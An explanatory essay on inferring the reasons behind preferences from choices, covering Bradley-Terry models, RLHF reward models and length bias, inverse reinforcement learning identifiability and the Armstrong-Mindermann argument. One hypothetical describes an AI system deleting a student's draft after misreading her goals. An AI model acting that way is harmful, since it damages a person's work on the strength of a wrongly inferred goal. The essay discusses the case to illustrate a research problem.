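# Can the reasons behind people's preferences be recovered from their choices?

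## What a choice records and what a reason adds

People's choices are a common source of evidence about what they want. Economists use purchases and survey answers to estimate how much buyers value the features of a product, psychologists use laboratory choices to study how people decide, and AI developers use comparisons between pairs of answers to train chatbots. All of them use choice data, which record the options someone faced and the one they picked, but not why they picked it. Researchers in philosophy, economics, psychology and machine learning disagree about whether anyone can infer the reasons for choices from such data, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason.

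A small example shows the difficulty. A woman who wants to rent a flat chooses one from each of four pairs. The flats differ only in two attributes (features on which options vary), size and quiet, each scored out of ten. In every pair, flat A is both larger and quieter, and she chooses it.

| Pair | Flat A | Flat B | "Take the larger" | "Take the quieter" | "Weigh both equally" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
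| 1 | size 7, quiet 8 | size 4, quiet 5 | A | A | A |
| 2 | size 9, quiet 6 | size 7, quiet 4 | A | A | A |
| 3 | size 6, quiet 7 | size 2, quiet 3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | size 8, quiet 9 | size 7, quiet 8 | A | A | A |
| 5 (not yet shown) | size 9, quiet 3 | size 4, quiet 8 | A | B | tie |

Three rules each fit all four of her choices. When a friend asks why she chose as she did, she says "I wanted quiet", which the choices neither support nor contradict.

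Pair 5, a large noisy flat against a small quiet one, would help distinguish the rules. The size rule leads to flat A and the quiet rule to flat B, while equal weighing leaves her indifferent, since both flats total twelve points. If she takes B, an analyst can rule out the size rule but not equal weighing, because an indifferent person takes B about half the time. To rule out equal weighing, the analyst would have to repeat the choice or offer her a pair in which a slightly quieter flat is much smaller.

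A rule or weight that an analyst derives in this way is an inferred criterion, and it can fit every choice without being anyone's reason. Quiet flats are often at the back of a building, where flats are often darker, so a person who wanted a dark bedroom might choose the same flats as someone who wanted quiet. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simpler example, in which someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. Cup colour then predicts the preference correctly, although the drinker does not care about it.

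### Stated, operative and justifying reasons

The woman's remark about quiet is a stated reason, which is what a person says made them choose as they did. An operative reason is what actually made them choose as they did, whether or not they can report it. A justifying reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the option, even if it had no influence on the choice.

Philosophers usually call the reasons that justify an action "normative" and the reasons people act on "motivating". T. M. Scanlon calls motivating reasons "operative" (Singh, *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. A corrupt minister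 might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. A record of what the two ministers did would be the same for both.

The entry also describes a case closer to the example of the flats, based on an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone who vacuums the house early in the morning may think there are two reasons to do so: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They can recognise both reasons and act on only one. Likewise, the woman may regard size and quiet as equally good reasons for taking a flat and still have acted on quiet alone. Some choices also have causes that the chooser never weighed. A tired person may take whichever flat comes first in the list, and its position then explains the choice even though the person didn't see it as a reason to choose that flat.

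Because the three kinds of reason can come apart, recovering each of them is a different task with its own test of success:

- **Stated reasons.** The analyst has to predict what the person will say, and the test is whether the prediction matches the person's words. Where the person is available, it is usually easier to ask.
- **Operative reasons.** The analyst has to know what the person would have done if the options had been different. If quiet produced the choice of flat A, then making flat A noisy and leaving everything else alone should be enough to change it. New choices can test this. The person's own account is evidence too, but how good it is depends on how well people know their own reasons.
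- **Justifying reasons.** The analyst has to establish the facts and judge whether they favour the option. Neither testimony nor further choices will settle that.

An example from Singh separates the last of these from the other two. Alice takes allergy medication because she believes, unreasonably, that she is having an allergic reaction. The belief motivated her, and she would report it sincerely. But she is not having a reaction, so she lacks the last kind of reason to take the medication. Even a complete history of the pills she took and declined would not reveal her mistake, because it concerns her body, not her preferences.

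Most researchers who study choice data are trying to recover operative reasons, although they do not always say so. Some check their results against stated reasons, which is reliable only if stated and operative reasons usually agree.

### The Bradley-Terry model and identifiability

The standard tool for turning choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, and the chance of choosing option *a* over option *b* rises with the difference between their scores:

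$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))}}$$

Here *s(a)* and *s(b)* are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

To connect scores with attributes, the analyst can write each score as a weighted sum. For the flats this is

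$$s = w_{\text{size}} \times \text{size} + w_{\text{quiet}} \times \text{quiet}$$

and the weights are the inferred criteria. The size rule puts a weight of 1 on size and 0 on quiet, the quiet rule does the reverse, and equal weighing puts one half on each. In pair 1, flat A leads by three points on both attributes, so all three sets of weights give a score difference of three and a 95% chance of choosing A. The three sets agree just as exactly on pairs 2, 3 and 4. On pair 5 the chance of choosing A is over 99% under the size rule, under 1% under the quiet rule, and 50% under equal weighing.

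More data of the same kind would not help. If the woman faced each of the first four pairs ten thousand times, the analyst would know the frequencies of her choices almost perfectly but could learn only the sum of the two weights. Statisticians say that the separate weights are not identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of the same kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how economists use the idea, Lewbel (2018) points out that the study of identification comes before estimation, because no method will reliably close in on the right value of a quantity that is not identified.

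Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how people behave and how the data were collected. One example is the Bradley-Terry model, in which people choose the worse option less often as the gap in value between the options grows. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how far different kinds of data determine a reward function, which is a numerical statement of how good each outcome or action is for an agent. They proved that comparisons by a person who errs in the Bradley-Terry pattern contain more information than comparisons by a person who never errs. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the options, whereas the error rate also measures the gap between them. Skalse and colleagues note that the result relies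 heavily on this precise pattern of error, and they think such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly for real people.

A failure of identification can also be harmless. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity unproblematic when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. A letting agency whose larger flats were always quieter by the same margin could use any of the three rules to recommend flats to this woman. It would need to know which rule was right only if a flat like those in pair 5 came on the market.

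Real options differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. An observer assumes that the small classes and the liberal arts focus mattered, and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. That assumption comes from the observer's knowledge of people, since the choice fits either explanation. Such knowledge is not built into a standard Bradley-Terry model, which treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible contributor. In the paper's experiments, a language model's encoder describes each option with 4,096 numbers, and each participant makes twenty choices. Without some further restriction, twenty choices leave nearly all of the space of possible weights on those numbers open.

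### Preference labels in AI training

The same model is at the centre of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the basic procedure in three steps:

1. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions.
2. They collect human preferences. In the usual set-up a person sees a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score.
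3. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

In the second step the Bradley-Terry formula does the work. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answer in each pair gets a higher score than the rejected one, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

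where *x* is the prompt, *y⁺* the preferred answer, *y⁻* the rejected one, *r* the reward model's score and *σ* the same S-shaped function as in the formula above. The amounts of data have grown. By Lambert's account, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, on about 33,000 prompts, while the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million preference pairs. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. It remains the main method for style and for preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

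Almost none of this data records what the person comparing the answers was thinking. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, describe each label as the end of a hidden process in which someone applied criteria, dealt with conflicts between them and chose an answer. One exception is *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people tick reasons from a fixed list alongside each preference.

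The missing reasons matter because raters do not always respond to the qualities developers hope they will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples: a rater may prefer a longer answer because it appears more helpful, or may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The reward model learns a score that fits these labels, whatever the reasons behind them. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this score represents whatever aspects of the answers the raters used on the sampled examples, and the data do not fully determine it elsewhere.

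Suppose that in some dataset the longer answers are mostly also the more helpful ones. Length and helpfulness then go together, as size and quiet did for the flats, and a reward model that scores length may fit the labels about as well as one that scores helpfulness. The problem is worse here than it was for the flats, because the third step of training pushes the language model towards new answers that score highly. If the score tracks length, the model can end up producing long answers that help nobody, so training in effect favours cases like pair 5. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF and calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective.

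### Three questions and the main views

Arguments about recovering reasons often mix up three questions.

Whether the choice data determine people's criteria depends on the options people faced and on the model's assumptions. In the example of the flats, adding one pair of options changes the answer.

Whether people know their own reasons is a question for psychology, and a record of choices cannot answer it unless there is something to compare the record with. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, reports a common philosophical view that people who act for a reason typically know that reason in a distinctively first-personal way, but many psychologists have doubted this view.

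**Do inferred criteria carry over to new cases?** *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes incomplete identification as the main obstacle to using learned reward functions for other purposes. When the data don't determine a single function, the learned one may differ from the intended one and fail in its new use. Criteria can also fail to carry over when the data did determine them, because people's priorities change. Someone who wants quiet above all while working night shifts may care more about space a year later.

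Whether a person knows her reasons is largely independent of whether her choices reveal them. The woman may know that she chose for the quiet, even though her four choices don't settle whether she did. A well-planned set of pairs might also determine how much weight she gives each feature, even if she could not have put those weights into words.

Four views dominate the literature. On one view, with roots in economics, a preference is only a summary of what someone chooses, so there is nothing behind the choices to recover. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, hold instead that preferences come from a person's motivating reasons and how the person weighs combinations of them, which suggests that suitably varied choices could reveal both. In a psychological tradition that began with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the view is that people largely invent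 explanations for their choices afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) set out to test this view in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, have argued that any behaviour fits many different goals, so an analyst can single out one goal only by making assumptions that go beyond the behaviour.

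## Inverse reinforcement learning: why behaviour fits many goals

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer learns to behave in ways that earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal control system could recover the objective it optimises, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to determine utility functions from observations. They also explain that a record of an agent's behaviour is enough to copy it in familiar surroundings, but predicting what it will do after the surroundings change requires knowing the rewards it responds to.

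Many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour even if the analyst assumes that the agent is perfectly rational. If the analyst drops that assumption, every reward function fits.

### Many rewards for one rational agent

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a* and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. It receives a reward *R(s, a, s′)* for each step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted reward. Most of the theory assumes that the analyst knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so its results describe what could be learned from unlimited data.

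Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found a great many. The simplest is a constant: if every step earns the same reward, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The woman's choice between flats is therefore consistent with her not caring which one she gets. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the function it selects is the right one.

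Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that further observation never rules out a constant reward function, under which the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. An indifferent agent may do anything, so it may behave exactly like an agent with real preferences, and no method could be right about both. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to be right only about agents that do have preferences.

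Rescaling is a second source of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, like counting money in dollars or cents, and it does not undermine an account of someone's reasons.

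Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, does more damage. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the "potential", to each state, and let it be zero wherever the process ends. Then define a new reward function:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state with high potential and pays it back on leaving.

Suppose a man can go home from his office directly or through a park. His discount factor is 0.9, and his true rewards are in the column headed *R*. The other two columns come from giving the park a potential of 10 in the first and −10 in the second, with a potential of zero everywhere else.

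| Step | *R* | *R′*, Φ(park) = 10 | *R″*, Φ(park) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Office to park | 2 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 − 9 = −7 |
| Park to home | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| **Total, direct route** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total through the park** | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 11 − 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | −7 + 0.9 × 15 = 6.5 |

He walks through the park in all three cases, but his reasons are different each time. Under *R* he mildly enjoys both parts of the walk. Under *R′* he loves getting to the park and is sorry to leave it. Under *R″* he dislikes going to the park but puts up with it for the pleasure of coming home from there. The arithmetic works for any potential and any number of steps, because each bonus cancels against the next repayment. The only term left is the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route.

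Cao and colleagues worked out the full extent of the ambiguity for agents who are rational with some noise. Such an agent takes every action with some probability and better actions more often, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. (The technical name is "entropy-regularised", because the agent's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour.) Write π(a|s) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*, λ for the amount of noise and T(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving to *s′*. Then for any function *v* whatever, the reward function

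$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

produces exactly the observed policy, and *v(s)* is how much the agent expects to gain from state *s* onwards. The analyst can make up the agent's whole outlook on the future and still find immediate rewards to match.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and three actions in each, a reward function of this form consists of thirty numbers. The policy supplies only twenty independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to one. Ten numbers remain free, one per state. The ambiguity arises, according to Cao and colleagues, because an action's appeal combines its immediate reward with the value of where it leads, and behaviour depends only on the combination. Many practical methods resolve the ambiguity with a tacit assumption. The popular "maximum entropy" approach,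 Cao and colleagues say, in effect treats the agent as myopic, so that all of an action's appeal counts as immediate reward.

### What several environments can settle

Watching the same agent in different environments removes some of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. Either only *x* is rewarding, or another square, *y*, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path. The analyst has to move the walls to tell these explanations apart. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that *y* has some value. In a third, the agent prefers *y* when it is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven. Together with the discount factor, this preference gives some information about the relative value of the two squares.

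They then suppose an experimenter who can arrange the environment at will, and give a procedure for recovering the rewards of all the states:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other member of the pair. Its choice reveals which of the two is more rewarding. One experiment can test many pairs at once and so halve the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
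2. For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble, with probability α of ending up in the worst state for good and 1 − α of ending up in the best. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is on the point of switching. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's value is 70% of the way from the worst to the best.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a few more experiments. Only the choice of units remains open at the end.

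Amin and Singh accept that nobody has such control over a real agent's surroundings, so they also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they used a single maze, the estimated reward for the worst-estimated square was off by more than 5 on average, even with the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried.

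A change in patience can help identify the reward function, just as a change of maze can. Suppose a second man has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5, and both choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The first man takes the park on 62% of days under all three reward functions in the table. The second man takes it on about 18% of days if *R* is right, 92% if *R′* is right and less than 1% if *R″* is right. Together, the two men's frequencies determine that the reward for going from park to home is 5, which rules out *R′* and *R″*.

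Cao and colleagues proved a general version. If two noisily rational agents share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in how their environments respond to actions, their policies usually determine the function up to an added constant. Unlike Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues also recover the scale, because they know how noisy the agents are and can measure rewards against that noise.

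The two settings must differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) connects the result with shaping and explains intuitively when the method fails. If the analyst can shape the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same altered function both times, then behaviour in the two environments can't distinguish that function from the true reward. When two experts act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a further condition on the environment. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations come close to failing the condition, small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward.

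A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. An agent with a month left plans further ahead than the same agent on the last day, so its behaviour over time resembles that of several agents with different horizons. Cao and colleagues show that one environment is enough if the rewards stay the same over time, the analyst knows the agent's reward at the deadline, and the agent's possible courses of action divide its time among the states in enough different ways.

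These results all assume that the rewards are the same in every setting. Researchers can arrange this for a simulated agent, but two people who differ in patience will usually also differ in what they enjoy, and one person may want different things in different places.

### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues, who count ambiguity as harmless when it makes no difference to the intended use, make the idea exact by sorting reward functions into groups twice. Two functions belong to the same group for a data source if unlimited data from that source would look the same under both. They belong to the same group for a use if they give the same result in that use. The data are good enough when any two functions that the source cannot separate are also equivalent for the use. Some of their results for a fixed environment are:

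| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of a fully rational agent, in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action, in every state | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that keep its average the same |
| Noisy comparisons between complete courses of events | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach |
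| Noisy comparisons between fragments of any length | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |

Nearly all of this ambiguity doesn't matter for computing the best policy in the same environment. The main exception is data from noiseless comparisons, which show only the order of the options. An agent that faces uncertain outcomes also needs to know how far apart the options are.

The shifts between outcomes in the second row become a serious problem when the odds change. If a train is equally likely to be early or late, a passenger who values both outcomes at 4 behaves like one who values them at 0 and 8. On a line where trains are nearly always late, the two passengers may behave very differently. Skalse and colleagues prove that such data can leave the learned reward function almost unconstrained in a new environment.

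Explaining someone's choices requires knowing more about their goals than planning for them does. A navigation app could serve the man in the example equally well with *R*, *R′* or *R″*, but anyone who wants to know why he goes through the park needs to tell them apart.

The last row of the table suggests doing so by having him compare parts of the journey. Under *R′* he would rate the walk from office to park above the direct trip home (11 against 6), but under *R* and *R″* he would rate it below. Under *R″* he would rate the walk from park to home above the direct trip (15 against 6), but under *R* he would rate it slightly below. These two comparisons would distinguish all three reward functions, but only if he judged each part by the rewards within it and ignored where it left him, as the model assumes. A person who imagines walking to the park may well be thinking of the walk home too.

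### When the agent may be irrational

Everything so far depends on the agent being rational or making only random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. The student probably misjudged how long the work would take, but an analyst who assumes the student is rational might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the student overvalues the near future might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

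A bias need not stop an analyst who knows about it from inferring a person's goals, and it can even help. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the analyst can't tell from the choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the analyst can tell. The difficulty arises when the analyst has to work out the goals and the biases together.

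In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair *(p, R)*, where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner, a procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p(R)* = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *(p, R)* fits π. To prove this, let *p* be the procedure that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

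For the woman choosing flats, each of these accounts fits:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Large, quiet flats | She takes the one she likes best |
| Small, noisy flats | She takes the one she likes least |
| Nothing | She has a fixed habit for every pair she could meet |
| Only to act exactly as she does act | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

The second account negates both the planner and the reward in the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −*p(R)* = *p*(−*R*), so an anti-rational agent who wants the opposite of what the rational agent wants behaves exactly as the rational agent does, because the two minus signs cancel.

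The analyst could use Pair 5, the large noisy flat against the small quiet one, to separate the size rule from the quiet rule only by assuming that she was trying to get what she wanted. Pair 5 cannot separate the rows of this table. If she takes the quiet flat, the analyst learns on the first account that she cares more about quiet than size, on the second that she dislikes quiet more than she dislikes size, and on the third that her habit includes one more entry.

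Observing the agent in new environments fails for the same reason. Moving the walls of a maze helped Amin and Singh because they knew the agent was trying to get the most reward. An anti-rational agent, which seeks the least reward, would take the same route through every maze if its rewards were reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would not help.

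A mistake about someone's reward function can be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that act on corrupted reward signals. The regret of a policy is the gap between the reward it gets and the reward the best policy would have got. If a person's reward function could be anything, then whatever an assistant does on their behalf, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

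Beliefs add to the problem, because a planner includes them too. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The same call fits two opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann note that inspecting her algorithm might settle the question, as long as the observer could tell what each part of it represented. In practice, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but they would rely on many assumptions about human beings to interpret what they saw.

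### Why simplicity does not pick out the true goals

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In most of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help in choosing between explanations of a person's behaviour. One might expect it to count against the idea that someone acts on a fixed habit for every conceivable situation, since that idea looks complicated.

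Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that contains the simplest planner and reward function fitting a person's behaviour can run the planner on the reward function to obtain the person's policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate account, in which the person either has no goals and follows the policy out of habit, or wishes to follow the policy and has a planner that carries out the wish. These degenerate accounts are therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest account that fits. The habit is complicated only because human behaviour is complicated, and every account that fits has to reproduce all of that behaviour.

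Next they argue that the account people would recognise as true is much longer. It has to separate desires from mistakes in every situation and give the size of each mistake. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A true account would have to record how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

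Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first half of the argument, assuming a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They call the second half a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. Even without the conjecture, whatever the true pair (*p*, *R*) is, the pair (−*p*, −*R*) fits equally well and is almost exactly as simple, since reversing two signs takes only a few symbols. A preference for simplicity therefore gives no good reason to think that someone wants a thing rather than its opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem, at least for the agent with no goals and a fixed habit.

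Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour must add "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation could supply these. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, because they judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The paper compares the result to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The essay *Learning values, or defining them?* questions whether there is a true reward function to find. It compares the question to a dispute over who won a football match when everyone already knows everything relevant that happened. On that view, a procedure for inferring values partly determines what those values are.

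### Replies

Some critics object that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but laws that do nothing would also fit if the initial conditions listed everything that ever happens. Nobody gives up on physics for that reason. The critics add that the true account of a person may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, since behaviour that comes from a mind with goals and biases may be harder to summarise in any other way.

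This reply weakens the second half of the argument, where Armstrong and Mindermann had only a conjecture. It has less force against the reversed signs. A physicist could build a bridge using either of two theories that make the same predictions for every possible experiment, but an assistant would do opposite things depending on whether it chose *R* or −*R*, even though both predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

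A more practical reply is that an analyst can learn people's biases from data, given a few modest assumptions. In an editorial note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah asks whether machine learning could find the biases and the reward at the same time, and summarises Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Shah and colleagues then tested how well an analyst could do with such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the analyst knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

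The experiment simulated people with computer programs that moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. One program was fully rational. Others gave too much weight to the near future, planned only a short way ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. A neural network learned how the programs planned, and the researchers then inferred the rewards. To score a method, they worked out the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned. They also checked how often the method predicted the program's actions after the walls had moved.

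| Method | True reward earned, average of 12 agents | True reward earned, rational agent | Actions predicted, rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume full rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume rationality with noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn the biases first, on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from a near-rational planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
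| Learn biases and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

On average, both methods that learned biases with some help did better than the methods that assumed a fixed kind of rationality. The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it shows that a method can predict choices well without identifying the agent's goals. Without the push towards rationality, the method predicted the rational agent's actions better than any other in the table, but what it inferred about the agent's goals was almost worthless.

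The results are only partly encouraging, because the learned planner was an approximation and this reduced the reward the method earned. When Shah and colleagues gave the method an exact model of how the rational agent planned, it earned 98.1% of the available reward. They concluded that the loss from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their experiments also had no human participants, and they describe the assumption that someone has the same biases across many tasks as very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

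A third reply draws on psychology. Nobody seriously believes that people consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, and decades of experiments have documented how human judgement goes wrong. An analyst can use this knowledge to discard the strangest accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will rule out the other wrong ones. But many similar accounts remain after the extreme ones are excluded. For example, someone might be rational in half of all situations and follow a fixed habit in the other half, and the situations could be divided in almost any way. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider the idea that many biases are efficient shortcuts, suited to the conditions in which humans evolved. This could reveal a lot about the planner, but in their view it wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

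None of these replies recovers goals from behaviour alone. The critics who appeal to physics rely on a preference for simplicity, Shah and colleagues on near-rationality or known rewards, and the psychological reply on facts about people from outside the record of their choices. The remaining dispute is over how much an analyst has to assume, and how badly the inference fails when the assumption is wrong. In the flat example, assuming that "she is trying to get a flat she likes" may be enough to dismiss the anti-rational account. The student's late paper requires a much more specific assumption about which mistake the student made.

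Even a correct reward function would not reveal a person's reasons, because different considerations can produce the same number. The man's reward of 2 for walking to the park could come from the trees, the exercise or the chance of meeting a neighbour. Some methods divide the reward into parts. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a weighted sum of features, but they take the features as known, so the analyst has already decided which considerations could matter. And if every route with trees also offers exercise, the man's choices cannot show how much weight he gives to each, just as the first four pairs of flats could not separate size from quiet.

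## The view that choices are all there is to know

Some economists would say that an account of the man's walk is complete even if it leaves out his reasons, such as the trees or the exercise. They argue that a science of choice has to predict what people will choose, and that a reason that makes no difference to any choice adds nothing to the predictions. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) use "behaviourism" for the strong version of this view, on which preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing what people do. On a milder version, people do have reasons, but economics can do without them. Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind, and that choices are evidence about them.

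### Revealed preference and "as if"

Economists once explained purchases by utility, the unobservable satisfaction a buyer gets from a good. In a 1938 paper in the journal *Economica*, Paul Samuelson complained that even modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from purchases instead. Suppose a shopper can afford either of two baskets of groceries and buys the first. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never buys the second basket when she could afford the first. The condition involves prices, budgets and purchases, but nothing in her mind. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) calls the usual picture of Samuelson as a committed behaviourist misleading. He finds that from about mid-1938 Samuelson favoured "ordinal" utility, in which the numbers show only the order of the options.

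Later theorists extended the idea from shopping to choices of any kind. One of their conditions, contraction consistency, requires that someone who picks an option from a set also picks it from any smaller set that still contains it. If a person always picks exactly one option, and the analyst knows what they would pick from every possible set, this condition is enough to produce a ranking.

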